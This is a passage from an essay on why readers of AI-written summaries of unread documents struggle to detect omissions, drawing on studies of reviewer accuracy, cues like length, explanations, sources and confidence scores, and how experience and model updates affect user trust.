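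The contract team could be in the same position. It asks for change-of-control clauses, but one contract gives a supplier the right of first refusal if the company sells a factory. A list without that contract fully answers the request but leaves out something the team needs for the sale. This is an omission under the definition used here, because the team had a real purpose that its question was too narrow to cover. Measuring recall on change-of-control clauses would not detect it.

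Telling the model about the sale takes one sentence and would help with some of these cases. But someone still has to work out which contract details matter for a sale, and that takes knowledge of what such contracts tend to contain. A lawyer who has handled ten sales has a checklist, but an owner selling a business for the first time may be unable to say what the summary should include.

Even people with the same purpose and training disagree about what a summary has left out. Bedi and colleagues built a tool that flags possible omissions and had two clinicians label the same small set of consultation summaries. The tool missed an average of 7% of the omissions per document according to one clinician's labels and 21% according to the other's. Models disagree too. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details, the models' agreement was 0.18 on a scale where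 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more details. Getting a consistent answer about what is missing therefore requires first writing down what the summary should include.

### Why a gap is harder to check than a false sentence

A reader can look up each of a summary's claims, so a summary with thirty claims needs about thirty checks, however long the documents are. Lin and colleagues point out that omissions offer no fixed set of claims to verify. To find them, the reader has to go through the documents, decide which facts are important and see whether the summary covers each one, so the work grows with the length of the documents.

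Omissions are also common. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only five hallucinations (fabrications). The numbers were closer in a study of emergency-department summaries by the older GPT-4, where 47% contained omissions and 42% hallucinations. Lin and colleagues themselves had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then gave two clinicians the ten most likely omissions in each summary, as ranked by an automatic detector. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten per summary.

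Human writers also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and every note differed materially from its transcript. In the one collection they break down, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies. They held the notes to a stricter standard than doctors normally apply, but a reader who assumes a human summary would be complete is judging the model unfairly.

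Readers can sometimes notice an omission from the text alone. A radiology report might describe fluid in the sinuses and then conclude "Normal study", and a careful reader of the report can see that the conclusion leaves something out. A nurse may notice that a medication summary has no line for allergies, because such summaries normally have one. In both cases, the reader can compare the text with what they expect it to contain. Three studies measured how often professional reviewers notice omissions.

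### How many omissions expert reviewers catch

In a 2025 study of AI and patient messaging in primary care, Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts for physicians to review. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians worked without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. They caught other, objective errors at roughly the same rate.

In a study by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians checked summaries of consultations and hospital stays against the source texts, highlighting any important content that was missing. In the 38 of 75 reviews they did without the researchers' tool, they found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes on average. The source texts in the two collections were short, averaging 52 sentences for consultations and 115 for hospital stays.

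The study was small and preliminary. GPT-5 also decided what counted as an omission, so the reviewers may have seen some of the details they were counted as missing and thought them unimportant. When clinicians labelled omissions sentence by sentence in a separate exercise, their overlap with GPT-5 was 0.66 for consultations and 0.80 for hospital stays, where 1 would mean identical labels. Given that disagreement, even a tireless reviewer would probably have reported well under 100% of the omissions GPT-5 identified.

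In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues gave 12 radiologists 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. Twelve of the errors were omissions, such as a finding missing from the report's conclusion or a dropped "no" before "fracture". Eight were insertions of wrong words or phrases. Adding up the study's counts gives these rates by level of experience.

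| Readers | Omissions caught | Insertions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four senior radiologists | 75% (36 of 48) | 88% (28 of 32) |
| Four attending radiologists | 67% (32 of 48) | 59% (19 of 32) |
| Four residents (trainees) | 44% (21 of 48) | 41% (13 of 32) |
| All twelve | 61.8% (89 of 144) | 62.5% (60 of 96) |

The radiologists knew to look for errors, and half the reports contained at least one. They could also spot many of the omissions by reading only the report. Their 61.8% is therefore probably higher than reviewers would manage in ordinary work on summaries of separate documents.

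Biro's physicians and Shen's radiologists did not catch omissions notably less often than other errors, which counts against the idea that omissions are especially hard for experts to see. Fox and colleagues found a large difference when models did the checking, and suggest it may be characteristic of machine reviewers. But both human studies measured only what reviewers noticed while reading. Neither let them check suspicious statements against a source, which should make fabrications easier to catch than omissions. On first reading, an expert may be equally likely to overlook an invented dose and a missing one. If the expert then verifies every dose in the summary, the check will expose the invented one but may not reveal the missing one.

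The radiologists' results also suggest that readers with less expertise miss more omissions. Residents caught 44% of the omissions and senior radiologists caught 75% in the same reports, presumably because the seniors had a better idea of what a complete report should contain. Someone who has an AI summarise a relative's medical file lacks that knowledge and in most cases has not read the file. None of the three studies tested such readers, but there is good reason to expect them to do worse than the residents.

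Expertise helps less with lists. A lawyer can see that a summary of a supply contract should have mentioned termination. But if she is given a list of 34 suppliers that omits eight, she cannot tell from the names which of the other 966 belong on it, unless she remembers one of their contracts. The second premise is therefore very nearly true for a bare list. It overstates the problem for an expert reading a summary of a familiar kind of document, because she may notice some of the gaps, though she cannot know from the summary how many others remain.

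### What readers put in the gap

Readers could allow for omissions they can't see by assuming that some exist, but psychological research suggests that people do this poorly. Consumer psychologists call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be to blame. Other participants saw a version with several major causes removed. They should have moved the whole share of those causes to the "all other problems" branch, but they moved only part of it. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to what the diagram left out.

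Estimating the causes of car trouble is a different task from reading a summary, but the diagram had a branch for causes it did not list, while most summaries include nothing to remind readers that details were left out.

How complete a text seems to readers can also depend on things outside it. For *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 readers, most of them with doctorates, to rate abstracts of machine-learning papers. The readers could not reliably tell which abstracts a model had written, but their beliefs about who wrote an abstract affected how comprehensive they judged it to be.

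Glassman and colleagues distinguish noticing a model's choice from judging it. A reader who has not noticed that something is missing cannot judge whether it should have been included, and may fill it in without realising. Their main example is another of Glassman's searches, for the chance of having fraternal twins at different ages. Google's AI-written answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for several age groups, all 35 or older. The figures seemed high to her, but they fitted her belief that older mothers have twins more often.

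The source page also gave a rate for women under 35, and it was the highest of all. The answer left it out, so a reader would naturally assume that younger women had a low rate. The page explained that all the rates came from women using assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer more than one embryo. The answer copied each number accurately, but without that context the numbers appeared to support a conclusion about natural pregnancies that the data could not show.

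Glassman found this out only because she clicked through to the page, where her browser highlighted the passage next to the missing context. In the folate search, she had opened the sources because the two extracts differed tenfold. The twins search also produced a second answer further down the results, but its figures matched the first because both came from the same page.

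## What readers go by: fluency, length, confidence and sources

Readers seldom see a warning sign as clear as the conflicting folate doses, so they mostly judge a summary by how well it reads, how long it is, how confident it sounds and whether it cites sources. The third premise is that these cues do not show how reliable a summary is.

A cue can help readers decide how far to trust a summary only if it differs between good and bad summaries. Fluency is a reasonable cue in human writing, since someone who writes clearly about a contract has usually understood it. But language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so fluency can't help readers pick out the poor summaries. Length, confidence and sources do vary, and researchers have measured how readers interpret them. Most of these experiments used short questions, so the results may not fully apply to summaries of long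 documents.

### Length

A long answer looks like the product of more work, and it gives the reader more to assess. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer answers help readers judge them better. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer to every question. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs and did not show to participants.

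The comparison used two measures. The first, calibration error, groups the estimates into bands, compares the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right, and averages the differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. Suppose a reader gives 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60 are right, then gives another 100 a 50% chance, and 50 are right. The differences are 30 points and zero, so the calibration error is 15 points. The second measure, the calibration gap, is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's.

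The second measure, of resolution, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's score and the readers'.

Both gaps were large. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, while readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Readers were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' internal confidence about which answers were right.

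In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers' confidence rose with each increase in length, although the longer responses were no more accurate. Readers did not get better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest responses, a difference consistent with chance.

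These models are old, and a newer model's explanations might be more informative, but readers' response to length is less likely to change.

Length is a somewhat better cue for summaries than for answers, because a longer summary of the same document can cover more of it. But the reader has to compare the summary's length with the source's, since a three-page summary can look thorough whether the source is 30 pages or 2,000. This comparison helps little with a list, because the reader does not know how long a complete list would be.

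### Explanations and reasoning traces

Readers have a better reason to go by explanations, since flaws in an explanation should help them spot a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 adults in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which got half of them wrong. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

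| Supplied with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, because Theta was right half the time and each question had two possible answers. Participants agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot group got wrong.

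Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by nearly five. On a seven-point scale of how well a response justified its answer, participants gave explained answers without sources an average of 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. After a bare wrong answer, 65% wrote one, but only 28% did after a wrong answer with an explanation.

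Many products also display some version of the model's reasoning, the text it generates before it answers. Readers might treat this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion, but research has found that it often isn't a faithful one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied how it affects people who could not check the answer. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation, and gave them problems most of them could not solve, taken from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. There were five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

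| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Points for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this weakly for one-sided explanations, but not for traces. Showing the full trace raised acceptance of right answers but did not change acceptance of wrong ones, and the group that saw no explanation had the highest rate of false trust. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so even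 a ten-point gap could be due to chance. This also applies to the better result for explanations that gave points on both sides.

The study is stronger evidence that none of these aids did much for people who could not check the answers. The five groups' accuracy ranged from 54% to 60%, and guessing would have produced 50%. Participants were also poor judges of which traces had helped them. When they said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

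### Sources and visible contradictions

Readers have grounds to treat citations as a sign of care, because an author who cites a source makes it easy for others to catch a mistake. In the Theta experiment, adding sources to answers that had no explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. When answers had both sources and an explanation, as they do in many products, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, almost the same as with neither.

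Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and had supplied sources, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. Even those who clicked usually went along with the wrong answer. Clicking may not account for the whole difference, because people chose for themselves whether to click.

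Links also affected people who didn't open them. Several participants wrote that sources made an answer more credible, and one called their absence "a red flag". Adding sources to a bare wrong answer raised participants' confidence in their own final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the experiment tested citations under the conditions where they are most useful.

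In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make the quality of each quotation visible at a glance. They gave 26 creative professionals an assistant that drew on 162 documents about climate storytelling. Both versions of the assistant answered with quotations and numbered citations. One version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely its wording matched the source.

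The researchers checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, most of them because the model had invented the words or attributed them to the wrong source. Participants moved the cursor over citations and underlined quotations about six times as often as in the plain version. But they opened only slightly more documents, 2.6 on average compared with 1.8, and that difference could be chance. Their trust in the tool rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, although both versions used the same model and settings. The coloured version also let people jump to the quoted passage and explore a map of the documents, so the colours may not explain all of the increase.

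More than nine in ten of the quotations were green. A green line showed only that the quoted words were in a document, but a reader may take it to mean more. In the contract folder, a clause quoted exactly from an agreement would be green even if a later amendment had replaced that agreement.

Contradictions are a more dependable sign of error. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The explanations were all short paragraphs, and the researchers caution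 that readers may miss contradictions in long or technical text.

An omission can also hide a contradiction. If two contracts give different suppliers the same exclusive right, a summary that mentions only one of them reads smoothly, and a reader looking for contradictions would trust it more than a summary that mentions both.

### Displayed confidence scores

A confidence score is meant to show readers which outputs deserve trust, but whether it does depends on the score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues presented at the AAAI-26 conference, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, they saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice so that half of it was wrong. The label fitted the advice in eight puzzles, with high confidence on right advice or low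 confidence on wrong advice. It was reversed in seven puzzles and medium in the other five.

Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the confidence labels matched the advice's accuracy, and by two points when they did not. The design partly accounts for this difference, since anyone who followed the labels would gain on the first set of puzzles and lose on the second. The experiment shows that people follow the labels. They were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the advice was labelled high-confidence, and they tended to keep a wrong answer when right advice was labelled low-confidence. Every participant saw the puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty or practice may have affected the size of the gain.

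In a study by Fregosi and colleagues, participants had little sense of which confidence labels to follow. They rated the usefulness of the advice on a four-point scale, giving high-confidence advice an average of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The averages for advice with fitting and misleading labels were much closer, at 2.21 and 2.09.

Real scores fall between these two extremes. The internal figures that Steyvers and colleagues extracted were far better than readers' guesses at separating right answers from wrong ones, so displaying something like them could help. But when *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed students ChatGPT-5's probabilities for each possible answer to a set of reasoning questions, it made no difference. Those students scored 47.0%, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only the model's answer.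 The model had often given very high probabilities to wrong answers.

### When explanations do help

The same experiment also produced the strongest evidence against the third premise. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 science and engineering students, in four groups of 20, ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with a model that answered six correctly. Students who saw the model's answer and its explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They were the only group that scored higher than the model's 60%.

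The explanations helped students judge both right and wrong answers. Students with explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% for those without. When the model was wrong, students with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. Explanations that merely persuaded students would have made them agree with more of the model's right answers but correct fewer of its wrong ones. Explanations written by human experts did less well, scoring 55.5% overall.

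The groups were small, and students still missed more than half of the model's errors. The larger obstacle to applying this result to unread documents is that the LSAT students had the passage, the question and the possible answers in front of them. A careful student could compare each step of an explanation with the passage and see when it relied on something the passage did not say. Someone who has not read a contract and is told why it has no change-of-control clause can check only whether the explanation sounds plausible.

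Even readers who can see the whole problem don't always benefit from an explanation, though. Cohen and colleagues also used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the model's answer, and then saw an explanation as text or a heat map. Accuracy rose from 37% to about 50% with the model's answer and stayed there after the explanation, while confidence went up. The researchers suggest that a verbal explanation is hard to map onto a pattern of shapes. Explanations seem to help readers who can see the evidence and compare the explanation with it, but someone with a folder of unread documents hasn't seen the evidence.

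### Judging answers drawn from documents

Of these experiments, one by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) is closest to the case of a folder of unread documents, because some participants judged answers about an article they could not read in full. The 162 participants checked facts that a model had extracted from three science news articles, such as where a study took place, what threatened an animal and what the main finding was. About 30% of the answers were plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce. One group could open the full article, a second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only a model-written explanation of why the answer was right.

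| Available to the reader | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | about 91% | about 74% | 46 seconds |
| Three matching paragraphs | 64.7% | about 84% | about 81% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | about 98% | about 40% | 25 seconds |

The two middle columns are estimates calculated from each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was 80.8% with explanations and 85.7% with the full article, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures don't show how differently the groups behaved. Readers with explanations accepted almost every answer, and were usually accurate because most of the answers happened to be right. They were also the fastest, and as confident in their judgements as the other groups. Their trust in the model that extracted the answers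 averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for readers of the full article.

Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, and its explanations pointed out errors only some of the time. A model asked to look for errors might have helped more. Participants who saw explanations did worst on lists and summaries, which most resemble what people request from long documents.

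With the three paragraphs, readers judged faster than with the full article and caught errors at least as well. People who have not read a source can therefore use excerpts from it, at least to judge whether a stated answer is true. However, the articles were short, and every planted error was a false statement, so none of the three groups had to notice an omission.

### Cues to what is missing

Quotations, citations, confidence scores and contradictions all attach to something the model wrote, so they help readers judge precision, meaning how much of what it wrote is correct. An exact quotation and a confidence score beside each entry on the contract list would help the team find the wrong entries. They would also make the list look better supported, so the team could come to trust the whole list more even though it was no more complete.

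To judge a summary's recall, readers would need cues about what the model had to work with and what it left out, such as a count of the files it opened or a note that 40 pages contained no readable text. Experts can supply a few such cues from their own expectations, but ordinary summaries seldom include any.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that breaks scientific papers and a model's answers about them into separate claims, then matches the two sets. It marks claims in the answer that the papers do not support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers used the interface to edit model-written text, and did a similar task with ordinary citations.

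Readers trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail, whereas the coloured quotations raised trust. The most likely reason for the difference is that nearly all of the colours were green, while PaperTrail pointed out faults. Neither result shows that trust became better calibrated, since that would require comparing trust with how reliable the answers were. PaperTrail also shows readers every omitted claim, so they still have to find the few that matter.

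Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much the participating researchers altered the model's text, and found no difference between the two interfaces despite the lower trust. They attribute this to limited time and the effort of working through the extra information, which some participants felt cluttered the screen.

The third premise is therefore too strong to hold for every cue. Contradictions and poorly matched quotations indicate errors, an accurate confidence score can too, and an explanation can help a reader who is able to test it. But all of these help a reader judge whether the statements in a summary are true. When the reader is judging whether the summary is complete, the premise holds for almost everything they normally see.

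## Whether experience corrects the impression

The fourth premise is that experience does not correct a user's impression of how complete the output is. One example predates language models by decades. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well lawyers could search just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from a large corporate lawsuit. IBM's STAIRS software found documents by the words they contained. The two principal defence lawyers made the requests, and two paralegals who knew the case ran most of the searches.

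The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that they believed it had found more than 75%. On average, the searches had found 20%.

Precision was easy to measure because the lawyers graded every document they received. To measure recall, the researchers had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained too few relevant ones unless it was unmanageably large. The researchers instead sampled groups of documents that nearly matched a search, such as those containing three of its four terms. The lawyers graded these samples without knowing that the searches had missed them. The estimates left out any relevant documents outside those groups, so average recall was at most 20%,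 apart from sampling error.

Precision averaged 79% over the 40 requests the researchers measured. Only one search reached 75% recall. The search with the lowest recall, 2.8%, retrieved only relevant documents.

Many of the missing documents used words the searchers had not thought of. When the lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with relevant names. People critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The search was therefore prone to miss evidence from the people closest to the event.

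The lawyers knew the case well and graded documents with almost perfect consistency, but nobody could remember everything in 350,000 pages. They saw only a stack of mostly useful documents. Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, attributes their confidence to what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", in which finding a lot on a subject makes it seem that little remains hidden.

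The lawyers may also have mistaken precision for recall, as someone might after checking the 34 listed contracts. Blair and Maron looked for signs of this in the requests where a lawyer had accepted the first set of documents. Precision averaged 85% in those sets and 79% overall, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps any reasonably useful set would have satisfied the lawyers.

A model that matches by meaning would avoid some of these failures, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the recall of current systems. The study also covered only two lawyers and one collection. But the lawyers overestimated recall because they saw only what the search had found, and someone reading a model's list also sees only what the model found. Gerard Salton, a leading retrieval researcher, objected that such recall was typical of working systems and even rather good. If he was right, many other searchers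 were probably missing most of what they wanted.

The outcome of the lawsuit, a $237 million dispute over the construction of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, did not correct the lawyers' impression either. According to Blair, the case had already settled when the study took place, partly because the defence had convinced the other side that it had better command of the documents. As far as the lawyers could tell, the system had worked, and they learned otherwise only because the researchers spent six months and almost half a million dollars measuring its performance.

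### What a clean record is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that each report from a model has a 20% chance of missing something material, and that 5% of those misses are ever discovered. Each report then has a 1% chance of containing a discovered miss. If the reports are independent, the chance of fifty in a row without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%. A flawless model would produce that record every time, so the record favours the flawless model by only 1.65 to 1. A user who had thought the model equally likely to be flawless or flawed in this way should now think there is a 62% chance that it is flawless.

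| | 5% of misses come to light | Every miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a visible failure in each report | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of fifty reports without one | 60% | about 1 in 70,000 |
| How far such a record favours a flawless model | 1.65 to 1 | 70,000 to 1 |
| Reports without a visible failure needed to favour it by 20 to 1 | 299 | 14 |

At one report a week, 299 reports would take nearly six years. On average, nine or ten out of fifty apparently good reports from the poor model would be missing something material.

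Further experience would not solve the problem, because the user sees only the misses that come to light. If a model misses something in 20% of reports and one miss in twenty comes to light, the user sees a failure in 1% of reports. The user would see the same rate with a much better model that misses something in 1% of reports, if every miss came to light. Even after a thousand reports, the user could not tell the two models apart without knowing what share of misses came to light, and that can't be worked out from the visible failures alone.

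A single visible failure is still informative, since it shows that the model is not flawless. If only one miss in twenty is discovered, each discovered miss represents about twenty in total. But a user who assumes that misses are nearly always discovered will treat the one they see as an isolated slip.

The omissions that users discover are also unlikely to be typical. If a summary leaves out an obligation to a supplier, the supplier may eventually enforce it. If it leaves out a rebate that the company could have claimed, the supplier has no reason to mention it. A user could therefore think that the model handles rebates better than obligations, even if it omits both equally often.

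### Kind and wicked environments

In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) give a more general account of when experience teaches people the right lesson. They call an environment kind if feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if it is poor, misleading or missing. In their example of a wicked environment, an early twentieth-century New York physician was known for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were clear. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because his hands were spreading the disease.

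Hogarth and colleagues compare the cases a person learns from with the cases they later judge. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. The contract team has the same problem if it opens only the contracts on the model's list. Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample might not help when the two sets of cases differ systematically. They add that it is unclear how people should correct for missing observations even when they know some are missing.

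The lawsuit over the transit system is more like the typhoid case. The other side settled partly because it believed the defence had command of its documents, and the settlement then made the search system look effective.

Reading summaries of unread documents gives a user little chance to learn what the summaries leave out, though the user may feel that a hundred jobs have taught them when to trust a model. Kahneman and Klein, who came to the study of intuition from opposing schools, agreed that a person's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They also concluded that a person's confidence is not a reliable guide to their accuracy.

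People can deliberately create kinder learning environments. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants watched simulated outcomes one after another, then made fairly accurate probability judgements on problems that people usually get wrong. A user could similarly ask a model to summarise documents they already know well, since they would recognise omissions immediately. But what they learned would apply only to similar documents and requests.

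### Generalising from one success to another task

Users who can see that a model got something right still have to judge what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such judgements in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

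For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer did not change people's estimate for the second. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. In a statistical model the researchers trained on the responses, the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If the same is true of summaries, hidden omissions deprive users of the evidence most likely to change their minds.

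Vafa and colleagues then used their statistical model to predict how well people would expect eight language models to answer questions, and compared those expectations with the models' actual answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from zero to one. The researchers also tried counting wrong answers 99 times as heavily as right ones, which suits someone who would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure of its answer. With this weighting, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca with 0.392. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its successes also led people to expect too much of it.

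In one example, people who saw Llama-2 70B correctly work out a quantity in economics became more confident that it could do a basic arithmetic problem, but it got the arithmetic wrong. A user who has seen a model quote a termination clause perfectly might likewise expect it to find every termination clause in a folder. Sandlund found that GPT-5.4 was far better at locating facts than at counting them, which suggests that this expectation could lead to serious mistakes.

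The difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca was small, and it is based on predicted beliefs, although the training data came from real people. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their estimate. Someone who has used a model every day for a year has much more evidence, at least for tasks where mistakes are visible.

### When a track record expires

Good evidence about one model may not apply to its successor. Anthropic listed long-context reasoning among the strengths of Claude Opus 4.6 when it released the model in February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on the eight-item version of MRCR, the test of telling similar items apart. The AINews newsletter *Context Drought* reported that several observers had called this a new high for long inputs. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, scored 32.2% on the same test.

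Both scores appear in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7, the technical report released with the model. It also reports a drop from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), an independent survey, gives Opus 4.6 a slightly lower score at a million tokens, 76%, which still leaves a decline of more than 40 points.

Anthropic disclosed the decline and stated that Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning was better at this kind of retrieval. But the system card is 232 pages long, and most users have probably not read it. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the new model "a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6" and advised customers to plan for two changes, both involving token usage. It also quoted a customer who praised the model's consistent performance on long contexts. That customer had used its own test of multi-step research, so its result and the MRCR score could both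 be accurate.

Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to criticism of the MRCR result by calling MRCR a bad test. He argued that it piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long contexts. He preferred Graphwalks as a measure of applied reasoning and said that Opus 4.7 had done very well on long-context code inside the company. He wrote that Anthropic had kept MRCR in the system card for "scientific honesty" but was phasing it out.

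Cherny's argument is more convincing for programming than for reading contracts. Chroma points out that long-context tasks often involve telling similar items apart. It sells search technology for such tasks, but its point does apply to a folder containing eight amendments to one agreement. Graphwalks is also artificial. Chroma describes it as a test in which the model traces connections through a network of hexadecimal codes. Neither test measures how often a model leaves a material clause out of a summary. Opus 4.7's MRCR score of 32.2% is a good reason for someone who handles near-identical documents to stop relying on their experience with Opus 4.6, but it does not mean that the newer model's summaries were less than half as complete.

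Hogarth and colleagues describe the same problem with their personnel manager, who keeps trusting a test without realising that a local university has lowered its admission standards. The first report from Opus 4.7 might look just as good to a user who has had fifty good reports from Opus 4.6, but Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, so prompts written for earlier models can produce unexpected results. If the user asks for "change-of-control clauses", Opus 4.7 might leave out clauses with a different name that an earlier model would have included.

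Experience with shorter documents can also be a poor guide to longer ones. GPT-5.2 scored 98.2% on MRCR's shortest inputs, but according to *Long Context Benchmarks*, its context window ended at about 256,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 accepted up to a million tokens but scored only 36.6% on inputs longer than 512,000. Someone who switched to GPT-5.4 to upload larger folders would have had no experience with the input lengths at which it did worst.

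Newer models can also be much better, as GPT-6 Astra's reported MRCR scores suggest, so users who judge a new model by an older one's record can trust it too little.

### When users notice a decline

There is good evidence that users can learn from experience in some kinds of work. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, confirmed the decline and traced it to three changes.

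| Change | Dates in effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users reported that the tool seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
| Instruction to keep most final responses to 100 words | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one of the company's evaluations |

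The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its evaluations. Users' experience revealed the decline, and the company credited those who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

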